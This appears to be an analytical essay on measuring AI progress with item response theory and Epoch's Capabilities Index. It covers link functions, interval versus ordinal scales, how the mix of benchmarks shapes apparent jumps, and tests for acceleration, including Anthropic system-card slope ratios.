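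Another of their tests, however, gave evidence against a single ability. The median correlation between models' rankings in different subjects was 0.43, whereas a single ability would typically produce 0.68. Fewer than 1% of the single-ability simulations gave a value as low as 0.43. So some models seem to be better at certain subjects, even though the items don't group clearly by subject. Tests based on subject labels could also miss abilities that cut across subjects, such as careful calculation.

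Safety benchmarks give less support for a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) concludes that results on eight benchmarks need at least two abilities, but its criteria differ on whether there are two or three. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) rejects a single factor for HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, but finds no stable best number of factors. Behaviour on requests to reproduce copyrighted text differs noticeably from the rest. This is unsurprising, because a developer can make a model refuse one kind of request without changing how it responds to another.

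More data don't settle the number of factors either. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) uses 5,055 models and 858 items and interprets three factors as quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. The analysts chose three because the results were stable and easy to interpret, so the study shows that three factors are workable but not that they are necessary.

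### People on the same scale

A single ability more clearly fails to explain the scores when people are included in the comparison. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. If a single ability determined scores and more of it always helped, a person who outscored a model on one test would also outscore it on the other.

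One extension of the ECI, from the summer of 2026, handles this by fitting four abilities with Bayesian methods. It includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers. The four abilities are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability, and performance on older question-answering tests. The leading AI models are ahead of every human group on the scientific benchmarks but still behind the experts on fluid intelligence. (The scientific lead says more about breadth of knowledge than about doing research.)

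Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six, so repeated fits of the four abilities initially gave different answers. Two added assumptions made the fit more stable. Experts had to be at least as good as non-experts on every ability, and newer models in a family were likely to improve on older ones, with larger improvements expected after longer gaps between releases. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

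The second assumption is reasonable for filling gaps, but it makes the estimates less useful for deciding whether progress is smooth. When a new model has few scores, the fit tends to place its ability near the family's expected path, so a real jump could look smaller than it was. Ho and colleagues' single-ability fit doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use release dates.

### How the benchmark mix can create a jump

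If models have several skills, a single fitted ability is roughly an average of them, weighted by the benchmarks in the data. Suppose there are two skills, coding and vision, and each benchmark tests only one of them. All the benchmarks have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Each new model has improved on the last by 0.2 units in both skills, and the latest has an ability of 0 in each, so it scores 50% on every benchmark. Its successor gains a full unit in coding and nothing in vision, so it scores 73% on the coding benchmarks and still 50% on the vision ones.

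A single-ability fit uses one value of θ for both results. Because all the benchmarks have the same curve, the best-fitting θ is the value at which that curve equals the average score.

| Benchmarks in the index | Average score | Gain in fitted ability | Compared with the usual gain of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 coding, 2 vision | 68% | 0.78 | 3.9 times |
| 5 coding, 5 vision | 62% | 0.47 | 2.4 times |
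| 2 coding, 8 vision | 55% | 0.19 | 0.9 times |

The same release looks like a major jump on the first index and an ordinary step on the last. Coding ability did jump, but on the first index this looks like a gain in general ability, and on the last it barely shows. Adding more coding benchmarks would make the first estimate look more certain, but it would still confuse a gain in one skill with a gain in general ability.

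Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. Missing scores can also change the mix of benchmarks for a single model. If a developer had published only coding results for the successor in the example, the fit would have given it the full one-unit gain.

Fitting each subject separately can reveal this kind of imbalance. For example, GPT-6 Astra's ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering differ by six points, equivalent to nearly half a year of progress at the usual pace.

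## Whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains

Converting six ECI points into nearly half a year of progress assumes that ECI is an interval scale, meaning that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on it. Calling a rise a jump makes the same assumption, because it compares the rise with earlier ones lower on the scale. Ballou (2009) explains in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that for a school test to have an interval scale, going from 15 to 20 points must represent the same gain as going from 25 to 30. Otherwise, any answer to who improved more reflects only how someone chose to number the scores.

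An ordinal scale gives only the order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since first and second place may be a tenth of a second or a minute apart.

### What sets the spacing

Nobody observes ability directly. At best, the answers to a benchmark reveal each model's chance of solving each item, so two scales that imply the same chances fit equally well. In the Rasch model, for example, one can replace every ability θ with ω = e^θ and every difficulty b with d = e^b. The chance of success then becomes

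P = ω / (ω + d)

The table shows three models attempting an item of difficulty b = 1, which makes d = 2.72.

| Model | Ability θ | Ability ω | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 27% |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 50% |
| C | 2 | 7.39 | 73% |

Both scales give these same chances, and they also give the same chances for every other item, so no amount of data could favour one scale over the other. The step from B to C is the same size as the step from A to B on the θ scale, but 2.7 times as large on the ω scale.

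The ω scale is already used to measure strength in the Bradley–Terry model, which rates players or chatbots from head-to-head contests. Truong and colleagues point out that this model is formally equivalent to the Rasch model, with an opponent's ability in place of an item's difficulty. Doubling a player's ω doubles the odds of beating any given opponent.

The same substitution works with any increasing function g. If F(θ) is an item's curve on the old scale, the new ability is θ* = g(θ) and the new curve is

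F*(θ*) = F(g⁻¹(θ*))

The new curve converts θ* back to θ and then applies the old curve, so every chance of success stays the same. Ballou quotes the psychometrician Robert Mislevy, who concluded in 1987 that a good fit is not enough to claim "scale properties stronger than ordinal".

The spacing of an ability scale comes from the link function, the analyst's assumed curve relating ability to the probability of success. Changing the scale's origin or unit doesn't affect the ratio between two gains, but changing the link function can.

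### The same scores under different links

Most analysts model the chance of success as a function of θ − b, using one of a few standard curves. The table uses four of these curves to compare two gains on a benchmark of equally hard items. The complementary log-log curve levels off faster near 100% than near 0%. The clipped line fitted Ho and colleagues' scores about as well as the logistic curve did.

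| Link | Ability gain from 50% to 73.1% | Ability gain from 95% to 99% | Second gain relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Normal | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Clipped line | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

If the two gains came from successive releases, an analyst using the logistic link would report that the second was clearly larger. An analyst using the normal link would report that they were nearly equal, and one using either of the other two links would report that the second was smaller.

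The logistic and normal curves are nearly identical after rescaling. A model whose ability is 4.6 logits above the difficulty of its items would fail one item in 100 under the logistic curve and about one in 290 under the matching normal curve. Telling the two curves apart would take many hundreds of items at that difficulty, almost none of them faulty.

Sometimes there is enough evidence to choose between curves. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of chess ratings, which moved from a normal curve to a logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. The evidence from AI benchmarks is rarely this clear. Even the chess results only show which curve works best if the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. They can't rule out the ω scale, where the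 chance depends on the ratio of the ratings, because it gives the same predictions as the logistic curve.

### The same step in ability and in minutes

Transformations between scales can also come from the data. For example, Ho and colleagues converted ability C into METR's time horizon with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. Suppose five successive record-holders have the abilities below.

| Model | Ability C | Gain in ability | Horizon in minutes | Gain in minutes |
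|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | | 16.4 | |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 23.8 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 34.4 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 49.7 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 150.5 | 100.8 |

The last gain is three times the previous one in ability but 6.6 times the previous one in minutes. Part of the difference arises because each ordinary step, measured in minutes, is 1.45 times as large as the one before. A fourth ordinary step would have added 22 minutes, and the last gain is about 4.5 times that.

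The two scales also show different trends for the first four models, whose ability rises at a constant pace while their horizons accelerate. Neither description is wrong, so a disagreement about whether AI progress is speeding up can easily be a disagreement about which scale to use.

### Lord's choice and the Rasch argument

Psychometricians knew about this problem long before anyone applied IRT to AI. In six sets of test data, Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found that harder items tended to have higher discriminations. He treated this as a feature of the scale, not of the items, and removed it by stretching the upper part of the ability range, which makes the curves of hard items less steep. Ballou reproduces the conversion from the journal version of 1975, in which the new ability is proportional to

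−0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

On the new scale, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is nearly three times as large as the step from θ = −2 to θ = −1 (2.05 against 0.69), so a test-taker who improved steadily on the original scale would appear to accelerate on the new one. Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring" the original scale.

Followers of Rasch have an answer that doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Suppose model A solves easy items 60% of the time, and model B solves hard items 60% of the time. B's extra ability then exactly offsets the extra difficulty. Suppose also that B solves the easy items 80% of the time, and a third model, C, solves the hard items 80% of the time. C's extra ability over B offsets the same increase in difficulty, so the gap between B and C equals the gap between A and B. This comparison requires knowing only which chances of success are equal.

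Ballou lists the conditions that such comparisons must meet to produce a consistent scale. If one model does better than another on some item, it must do better on all of them, and if one item is harder than another for some model, it must be harder for all models. The offsets must also agree with one another throughout the table. Mathematicians call a table that meets all the conditions an additive conjoint structure, and each chance in it can be written as a function of an ability plus an item value. Only a change of origin or unit preserves that sum, which is why followers of Rasch claim that the scale is an interval scale.

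The conditions fail when items differ in discrimination. For example, if two items both have difficulty 0 but discriminations of a = 2 and a = 0.5, a model of ability 1 solves them 88% and 62% of the time, while a model of ability −1 solves them 12% and 38% of the time. Which item is harder therefore depends on the model. The Rasch argument doesn't cover the ECI, which gives each benchmark its own slope, or most IRT fits to AI benchmarks, which give each item its own discrimination.

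Even when data meet the conditions, the choice of scale remains open, because the offsets between ability and difficulty fit a sum on the θ scale and a ratio on the ω scale equally well. Ballou's research summary, also called *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, concludes that the claim to an interval scale depends on an arbitrary assumption about how difficulty and ability interact. The Rasch approach does clearly define equal gains as those that offset the same increase in difficulty, but this doesn't establish whether anyone cares about gains in that sense.

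There are doubts within the Rasch tradition too. *measurement in science* (2014), from a site on Rasch measurement, compares school mathematics with height. People broadly agree on what height is, whether of a person or a room, but they can't be sure that a seventh-grade mathematics test measures the same thing as a sixth-grade one. Wendy Yen, whom Ballou also quotes, made a similar point about reading. A child learns the names of letters, then their sounds, then the meanings of groups of letters, and it is hard to say how many units apart these steps should be. She concluded that test users can choose the best scale for a given purpose but can't determine which scale is right.

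### Michell's objection and Mokken's models

Lewis reports an objection from Joel Michell, a psychologist who has long argued that psychometricians assume the traits they measure are quantities without showing it. If every item discriminated perfectly, a model would solve all items up to its ability and fail the rest. Suppose three such items have difficulties of 1, 2 and 7, and three models solve one, two and three of them. Changing the difficulties to 1, 2 and 3 would not change any of the answers, so the answers show only the order of the models. The information about spacing disappears as the items improve, which is strange if the scale was measuring real distances.

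Lewis replies that a perfectly sharp item may not be a better instrument. It shows only whether a model is above the threshold, whereas an item with a gradual curve also indicates how far away the model is. This works only if the unpredictable part of the answers reflects ability rather than unrelated noise.

That condition is doubtful for AI models. In METR's curves, a model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, largely because tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for the model. The steepness of the curves therefore depends on the mix of tasks that METR's task-makers happened to create, which makes it a weak basis for setting the size of a unit of ability.

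One response is to rank AI models without measuring the distances between them. Robert Mokken's ordinal models assume that there is a single ability and that the chance of answering any item correctly never falls as ability rises, but they don't otherwise specify the shape of the item curves. A more able AI model therefore has an expected score at least as high as a less able one's. This is enough to rank AI models and test whether the ranking is consistent across items, but saying that one gain was twice another has no meaning under these assumptions.

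### Joining school tests across grades

The closest human counterpart to the ECI is a scale that covers several years of schooling. Third-grade and fourth-grade tests differ in content and difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Putting them on a common scale is called vertical scaling, and Briggs describes two ways to do it in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*: a method that Louis Thurstone published in 1925 and a newer family of methods based on IRT. Psychometricians have argued for decades about whether the results show learning slowing as children get older.

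Schulz and Nicewander (1997), in *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth*, showed how the choice of scale can determine the answer. They imagined pupils in grades 1 to 12 whose average IRT ability rises every year, but by less each time, with the same spread of ability in every grade. They then converted each pupil's ability into a grade equivalent, a scale on which 5 is the median performance of fifth-graders.

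| | IRT ability | Grade equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the typical pupil | slows down | constant, one unit a year |
| Spread within a grade (standard deviation) | constant | rises from 0.68 to 2.0 |

The pupils are in the same order on both scales, but on one, learning slows and the gap between strong and weak pupils stays the same, while on the other, learning continues at a steady pace and the gap triples. Schulz and Nicewander mention an earlier comparison of the two scales by Seltzer, Frank and Bryk, who concluded that the choice of scale can influence decisions about whether an educational programme works.

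They also applied the idea to height, using measurements of 160 boys aged 3 to 18. The boys grew by an average of 5.2 cm between 10 and 11, 7.4 cm between 13 and 14, and 1.0 cm between 17 and 18. In age equivalents, where a boy's height becomes the age at which it is typical, the median boy grew by about one unit in each of those years, so the adolescent growth spurt disappears. We know the age scale is the misleading one because anyone can check that centimetres are equal by laying rods end to end, but there is no such check for test scores.

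A similar scale for AI would rate each model by the date on which any model first reached its level. The highest rating would then rise by exactly one year per year, so even a huge breakthrough would not show up as a faster gain.

Different IRT methods agree with each other better than they agree with grade equivalents. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* used statewide Colorado reading results from 2003 to 2006 to build eight scales, varying the IRT model, the linking method and the ability estimation method. These choices made the measured growth larger or smaller, but it slowed on all eight scales. This is good evidence that the slowdown doesn't depend on the details of an IRT fit, but much weaker evidence that children really learn less each year, because the spacing of all eight scales depends on related assumptions.

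Tests that get harder can also change the unit. Yen, in *Increasing Item Complexity*, notes that when psychometricians fit the three-parameter model to tests over a wide range of difficulty, the harder tests often show higher discriminations and a smaller spread of ability. She examined whether the growing complexity of the items could be the cause. If so, equal improvements would look smaller at the top of the scale. The Colorado study found little sign of this shrinkage, but AI benchmarks cover a much wider range of tasks than a state reading test, and their hardest tasks often involve many more steps. (Lewis bases an explanation of the apparent acceleration of AI in 2024 on a related change in benchmark slopes.)

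### The argument that AI capability has no good axis

Lewis's essay applies these problems to AI. He argues that claims such as "progress is exponential" or "AI is hitting a wall" need an interval scale of capability, and that nobody has one. To get from a score to capability, an analyst has to infer the quantity that the test measures, then relate it to what people care about. A loose connection at each step is enough to say that one model is probably better than another, but claims about the size of a gain need both connections to be almost exact.

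He illustrates the second step with football. Sprinting speed has excellent units, and faster players tend to be better, but running 10% faster doesn't make someone a 10% better footballer.

On the first step, Lewis concedes that the choice of link function makes fairly little difference to the overall picture. Models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order, so a chart that ignored the spacing between scores would look similar. He still thinks rank would be a terrible measure of pace, because a developer could raise the top rank by 100 places by releasing 100 tiny upgrades instead of one large one.

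However, a high correlation across the whole range is only weak evidence that the size of any single step is reliable. The logistic and normal links also put models in the same order, but switching between them changed the relative size of the two gains in the earlier example by about a third. This uncertainty matters for judging whether one release was a jump, but has little effect on estimates of how far AI has come since 2023.

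Lewis's stronger objection to the ECI is that the fit assumes the same curve for every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. If models were improving more slowly but each new benchmark's items covered a narrower range of difficulty, scores could keep rising as fast as before. The ECI can detect this in principle, because the shared curve lets it estimate each benchmark's slope. But if benchmarks can have curves of any rising shape, the data can't distinguish a slowdown in models from a change in benchmarks. This objection is sound, since a benchmark with two clusters of difficulty has a plateau that no logistic curve can match.

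Lewis argues that a slightly harder task often takes a person several times as long, and that human completion times tend to vary by multiples. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it paid to attempt tasks from its codebase. Lewis therefore suggests that human time grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and a person's ability. If so, exponential growth in AI time horizons could reflect steady growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models rises roughly with the logarithm of human time, which partly supports this.

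He also argues that treating minutes as capability leads to an absurd result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so that update would be a larger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because any quantity that more than doubles has the same property. A company whose annual revenue grows from $293 million to $719 million has added more than its previous revenue, and that doesn't make dollars a bad unit for revenue. The example does show that minutes don't match most people's sense of capability. The oddity disappears on a logarithmic scale, where the update was about 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.4 between GPT-4, with its horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5. As Lewis acknowledges, the newest models' horizons are also very uncertain, and the update looks much smaller when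 measured by the 80% horizon.

The essay's point about the step from test to capability is the hardest to answer. Even if a set of AI benchmarks met all of Rasch's conditions, a unit on the resulting scale would still describe the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. A model with 1,000 times the odds on coding questions need not be 1,000 times better at coding. No link function can fix this, because the problem lies in the questions themselves.

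Lewis recommends replacing general questions about capability with specific ones. To judge whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk, one could look at recorded incidents or insurance premiums. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, another post on the same forum, suggests tracking milestones separately, showing sample outputs from different models side by side, and using data on adoption and economic impact, though it accepts that such data arrive more slowly and are harder to measure.

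### Justifying a scale by what it predicts

An imperfect scale can still be useful. One reader of Lewis's essay replied that even temperature has no uniquely correct scale, since one degree matters a lot near absolute zero and hardly at all inside a star. Engineers work with such scales by listing the outcomes they need and the quantities they can measure, then testing whether the measurements predict the outcomes.

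The ECI's method passes some tests of this kind, including the prediction of METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues also compared ability with the computation used in training, within families of models that shared a training recipe. Their formula is

C = k ln(F) + b

where F is the amount of computation and b reflects the quality of the recipe. Training with ten times as much computation raised estimated ability by about 0.41 units among the original LLaMA models, 0.46 among LLaMA 2 models and 0.28 among LLaMA 3.1 models. If units meant the same amount everywhere and the recipes were equally good at using computation, the three figures would be equal. They are of similar size, which is mildly encouraging, but each family had only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the low figure for LLaMA 3.1.

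Prediction can also help choose between scales for forecasting. For the first four models in the table of horizons, extending the steady trend in ability gives a predicted horizon of 315 minutes five releases later, while extending the latest gain in minutes gives 127. Both scales describe the four past models perfectly, but the actual result would show which gave the better forecast.

Analysts who choose a scale because it makes past progress look straight can't use that straightness as evidence that progress is smooth. Grade equivalents likewise make learning look steady because of how the scale is defined. Ho and colleagues' fit doesn't use release dates, so it avoids this problem, but the straightness of its trend still depends on the logistic link.

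If a scale is justified because it predicts some outcome, it is justified only for that outcome. An employer who pays for work by the hour might reasonably prefer minutes to ability units. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gains to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By that measure, o1-mini is about half a step above GPT-4, but they warn that people's intuitions about such steps may not be reliable. According to Lewis, the estimated gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 doesn't match users' impressions because nothing in the method makes its intervals match how impressive a model seems.

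### Statements that hold on every scale

Some claims about progress use only the order of abilities, so they remain true after any increasing transformation. Others depend on the spacing.

| Statement | Holds on every increasing scale? |
|---|---|
| Model B is more able than model A | Yes |
| Model B was the most able model when it came out | Yes |
| The 90% intervals for A and B overlap | Yes |
| The best model's ability did not rise for a year | Yes |
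| The gain from A to C was larger than the gain from A to B, with B between them | Yes |
| One gain was three times as large as another | No |
| Progress accelerated | No |
| Ability rose at a constant pace | No |
| One developer's models are more able on average than another's | No |

As an example of the last row, suppose one developer's two models have abilities of 0 and 3, and another's both have 1.6. The second developer has the higher average ability (1.6 against 1.5), but on the ω scale the first does (10.5 against 5.0). Medians over an odd number of models can't reverse in this way, because the median is always the value for one of the models, and changing the scale doesn't change the models' order.

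A "yes" in the table means only that changing the scale doesn't affect whether the statement is true. The order can still be wrong because of noise or a change in the mix of benchmarks.

Claims about jumps all fall in the "no" group, but a very large jump can remain unusually large after a moderate change of scale. If a transformation stretches no part of the scale more than k times as much as any other, a gain r times as large as another remains at least r/k times as large. Lord's conversion stretches the scale about four times as much near θ = 2 as near θ = −2. Between those levels, a gain three times the usual size could be ordinary on his scale, while a gain ten times the usual size would remain at least 2.5 times as large.

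## How volatile progress looks on latent scales

A gain ten times the usual size would still look large after most changes of scale, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has shown no gain close to that size since mid-2024. Late that year, the steps to OpenAI's first reasoning models each equaled about five months of progress. Steps that small can look larger or smaller depending on measurement error, release dates and the choice of benchmarks.

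### Measuring a jump

Suppose the best models' ability has risen by 12 points a year, and the trend line is now at 140. The previous best model scored 138 three months ago, when the trend line was at 137. A new model now scores 145.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation from trend | score minus the trend's value on the same date | 145 − 140 = 5 points |
| Years of earlier progress in one step | gain over the last record, divided by the earlier yearly rate | 7 / 12 = 0.58 years |
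| Spread of deviations | standard deviation of all record-setters' deviations | needs several models |
| Change of slope | slope of the trend after some date, divided by the slope before it | needs several later models |

AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden progress in past technologies, measures a step by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, which lets it compare very different technologies. In the example, the step equals seven months of progress, but the new model is only five months ahead of the trend. The numbers differ because the last record was set three months earlier and was already one month ahead of the trend.

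The spread of deviations from the trend is the most direct measure of volatility. A five-point deviation would be remarkable if earlier record-setting models had all been within one point of the trend, but ordinary if they had typically been four points away from it.

On the day a model is released five points above a trend of 12 points a year, a one-off jump looks the same as the start of faster progress. If later models keep improving by 12 points a year, they will stay five points above the old trend line. If the pace has doubled, they will be 17 points above it a year later.

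### From ability steps to score steps

A benchmark converts a step in ability into a step in score roughly as follows:

change in score ≈ S′(θ) × change in ability + chance error

S′(θ) is the slope of the score curve, best taken midway between the two models. For Epoch's curves, it equals αS(1 − S), where α is the benchmark's slope parameter and S is the expected score. Midway between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, the expected score on ARC-AGI is 23%, so the slope is 0.21 × 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points per ECI point. The models are 6.1 ECI points apart, so the expected rise is about 23 percentage points.

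Luck affects ability estimates more on benchmarks with shallow slopes. If a benchmark has 100 items and two models both score around 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. That is equivalent to 1.3 ECI points with a slope like ARC-AGI's and 3.5 with a slope like WeirdML's.

### Epoch's record-setting models

The next table uses Epoch's list of 1 September 2026 and converts each gain into months at 15 points a year, Epoch's estimate of the pace since spring 2024. The last two columns show the score increases that Epoch's curves for ARC-AGI and WeirdML predict.

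| Step | ECI | Months of progress in the step | Months between releases | Expected rise, ARC-AGI | Expected rise, WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-preview | 130.0 to 135.9 | 4.7 | 3 | 8 points | 9 points |
| o1-preview to o1-mini | 135.9 to 136.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 2 points | 1 point |
| o1-mini to o1 | 136.6 to 142.7 | 4.9 | 3 | 23 points | 12 points |
| o1 to o3 | 142.7 to 147.1 | 3.5 | 4 | 23 points | 9 points |
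| o3 to GPT-5 | 147.1 to 150.0 | 2.3 | 4 | 14 points | 6 points |

The steps to o1-preview and then to o1 are almost equal in ability, but the second should raise the ARC-AGI score nearly three times as much. Someone following only that benchmark would see a modest gain in September 2024 and a much larger one in December. The actual scores fit the curve fairly well. o1 scored at most 32%, compared with an expected 36%, and the released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting, compared with an expected 59%. Some of this agreement is circular, because ARC-AGI scores are among the data used to calculate the ECI.

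Progress on the ECI was uneven too. The best models made just over ten months' progress in the second half of 2024, then rather less than usual up to August 2025. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that conversion, the steps to o1-preview and o1 each equalled a little more than one doubling.

The record ECI score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. Several other models set records in between, and Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by only 0.8 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which is 3.5 points above Fable 5 and about what the usual pace would give in three months. Yet Astra doubled the best comparable score on ARC-AGI-3.

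A straight line fitted to the six models in the table and Claude Fable 5 rises by 15.7 points a year. o1 is furthest above the line, by 2.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is furthest below, by 2.7. The standard deviation around the line is about 2 points, or six to seven weeks of progress. This is no larger than the standard error of a new model's score, which is also about 2 points, based on Fable 5's 90% interval. Older models probably have smaller errors because more benchmarks cover them, but seven models are too few to show that ability itself was volatile.

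The amount of earlier progress a step represents, measured in years, depends on the period used to set the pace. At the slower pace before spring 2024, roughly 8 points a year, the step to o1-preview equals more than eight months of progress instead of five.

### What shapes the series

Refitting the index can shift part of a gain from one pair of neighbouring models to the next. The gain from o1-mini to o1 is roughly twice as large in the September 2026 list as in the paper by Ho and colleagues, while the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini fell from 8.3 to 6.6 ECI points.

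Developers also decide how to divide progress into releases. If OpenAI had kept its early reasoning models private until o1 was ready, the record would have risen by 12.7 points in one step, equivalent to ten months of progress. The technology would have been the same, and o1 would still have been 12.7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six months later. Deviations from trend are therefore a better guide than step sizes when developers release models at different intervals.

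Looking only at record-holders adds another distortion, because releases that fall short of the record never enter the series. If luck inflates a record-holder's score, the step up to it looks too large and the next step too small, and the next real improvement may not appear at all. Leaving out a record-holder merges two steps into one larger step. Ho and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the models that advanced the record after o1, so including it would split the step from o1 to o3.

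### A test for acceleration

Epoch AI says that the absolute slope of the ECI trend has no meaning, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. This assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal gains, which depends on the link function. Ho and colleagues test for such a change by fitting two straight lines to the record-setting models, one before a break and one after it. They estimate the date of the break as part of the fit, and they count the change as an acceleration if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one.

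In the real data, the break falls in April 2024. The slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 ability units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below their threshold. Including data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the break to mid-2024.

A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Ho and colleagues attribute this to reasoning models, which set every record in their data after October 2024. They admit they chose the most unfavourable date for the forecast.

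Reasoning models could still have caused the April break, even though it came five months before o1-preview. If ability rises slowly and then jumps, a fit made of two connected lines can only approximate the jump if the steeper line starts before it.

The early slope also depends heavily on where the series begins. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, estimated ability rose from 1.60 to 1.77, or about 0.15 units a year, less than half the early slope of 0.352. The fitted line is presumably much steeper because it includes weaker models that held the record just before GPT-4. If the series began with GPT-4, the later acceleration would look much greater.

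To find out how reliable the test is, Ho and colleagues simulated progress with a known change of pace. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Benchmark difficulty rose steadily, while the models' ability began to rise faster at a set date. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0 or 100%. They then fitted the ability scale and looked for a change of pace, as they had with the real data.

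With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if it affected all models. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Larger accelerations were not much easier to detect than a doubling.

The test often raises false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This happens partly because the fit uses whichever break best matches the noise. Suppose that 20 out of 100 periods contain a real doubling and that the test catches all of them. At the average rate, it would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues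 therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

Real conditions may also be harder than the simulation, which assigned benchmarks to models at random. Developers mostly run new models on new benchmarks, so errors in linking the benchmarks can distort the trend.

Epoch's later estimates broadly agree with the paper's. With data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had grown by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, it put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The pace therefore seems to have held roughly steady after 2024.

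Forecasts depend heavily on whether the 2024 change was real. Three years of progress would add 2.07 units at 0.689 units a year, but only 1.26 at 0.42, the average rate when the data start before 2023. The difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, it would make the time horizon about 20 times longer.

### Anthropic's slope ratios

Anthropic runs a similar test on its models, using its own version of Epoch's index. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview divides the slope of the trend after a break by the slope before it, placing the break at each of the three previous models in the series in turn. The ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3.

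The range is wide because the later line covers so few models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the last record-setter before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. That later slope is little more than the gap between two models divided by the two months between their releases. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a month later, the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3.

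The distance above the trend is easier to interpret. Anthropic published it in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at that rate, and Opus 4.7 is only 1.0 point above it.

Anthropic warns that the error bars are large, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It considers the choice of benchmarks the largest source of uncertainty. Removing families of benchmarks or groups of models left the slope ratio fairly stable. Anthropic also tested whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It did this by refitting the scale at each past release date with only the data available at the time, but it gives no figures from that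 check.

The published intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic refits the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so if ability were a simple average over independent benchmarks, the results would vary only half as much as they would with entirely new benchmark sets of the original size. In a later edition, Mythos Preview's interval runs from 156.2 to 162.8, and doubling its width would make a deviation of 5.8 points much less conclusive. Some of the error would cancel out, though, because the same benchmarks also determine the earlier models' scores.

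The cause of a steeper slope has to be established from other evidence, and Anthropic gives several reasons for not attributing this one to AI speeding up its own development. Staff told Anthropic that the advances they could identify came from human research. This is the most direct evidence, but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic says it can't publish the details. The earlier models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were less capable. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thinks this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since research also needs computing power. Several major discoveries initially claimed for the model proved less significant on closer inspection.

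### A higher level or a faster pace

Later models can help distinguish a one-off gain from a lasting change of pace. The Claude Mythos 5 card puts the model at 161.3 and Mythos Preview at 158.9. Anthropic concludes that the old trend shifted upwards once and then continued at the same pace. It calls the result inconsistent with compounding acceleration, in which each model's gains would speed up work on the next.

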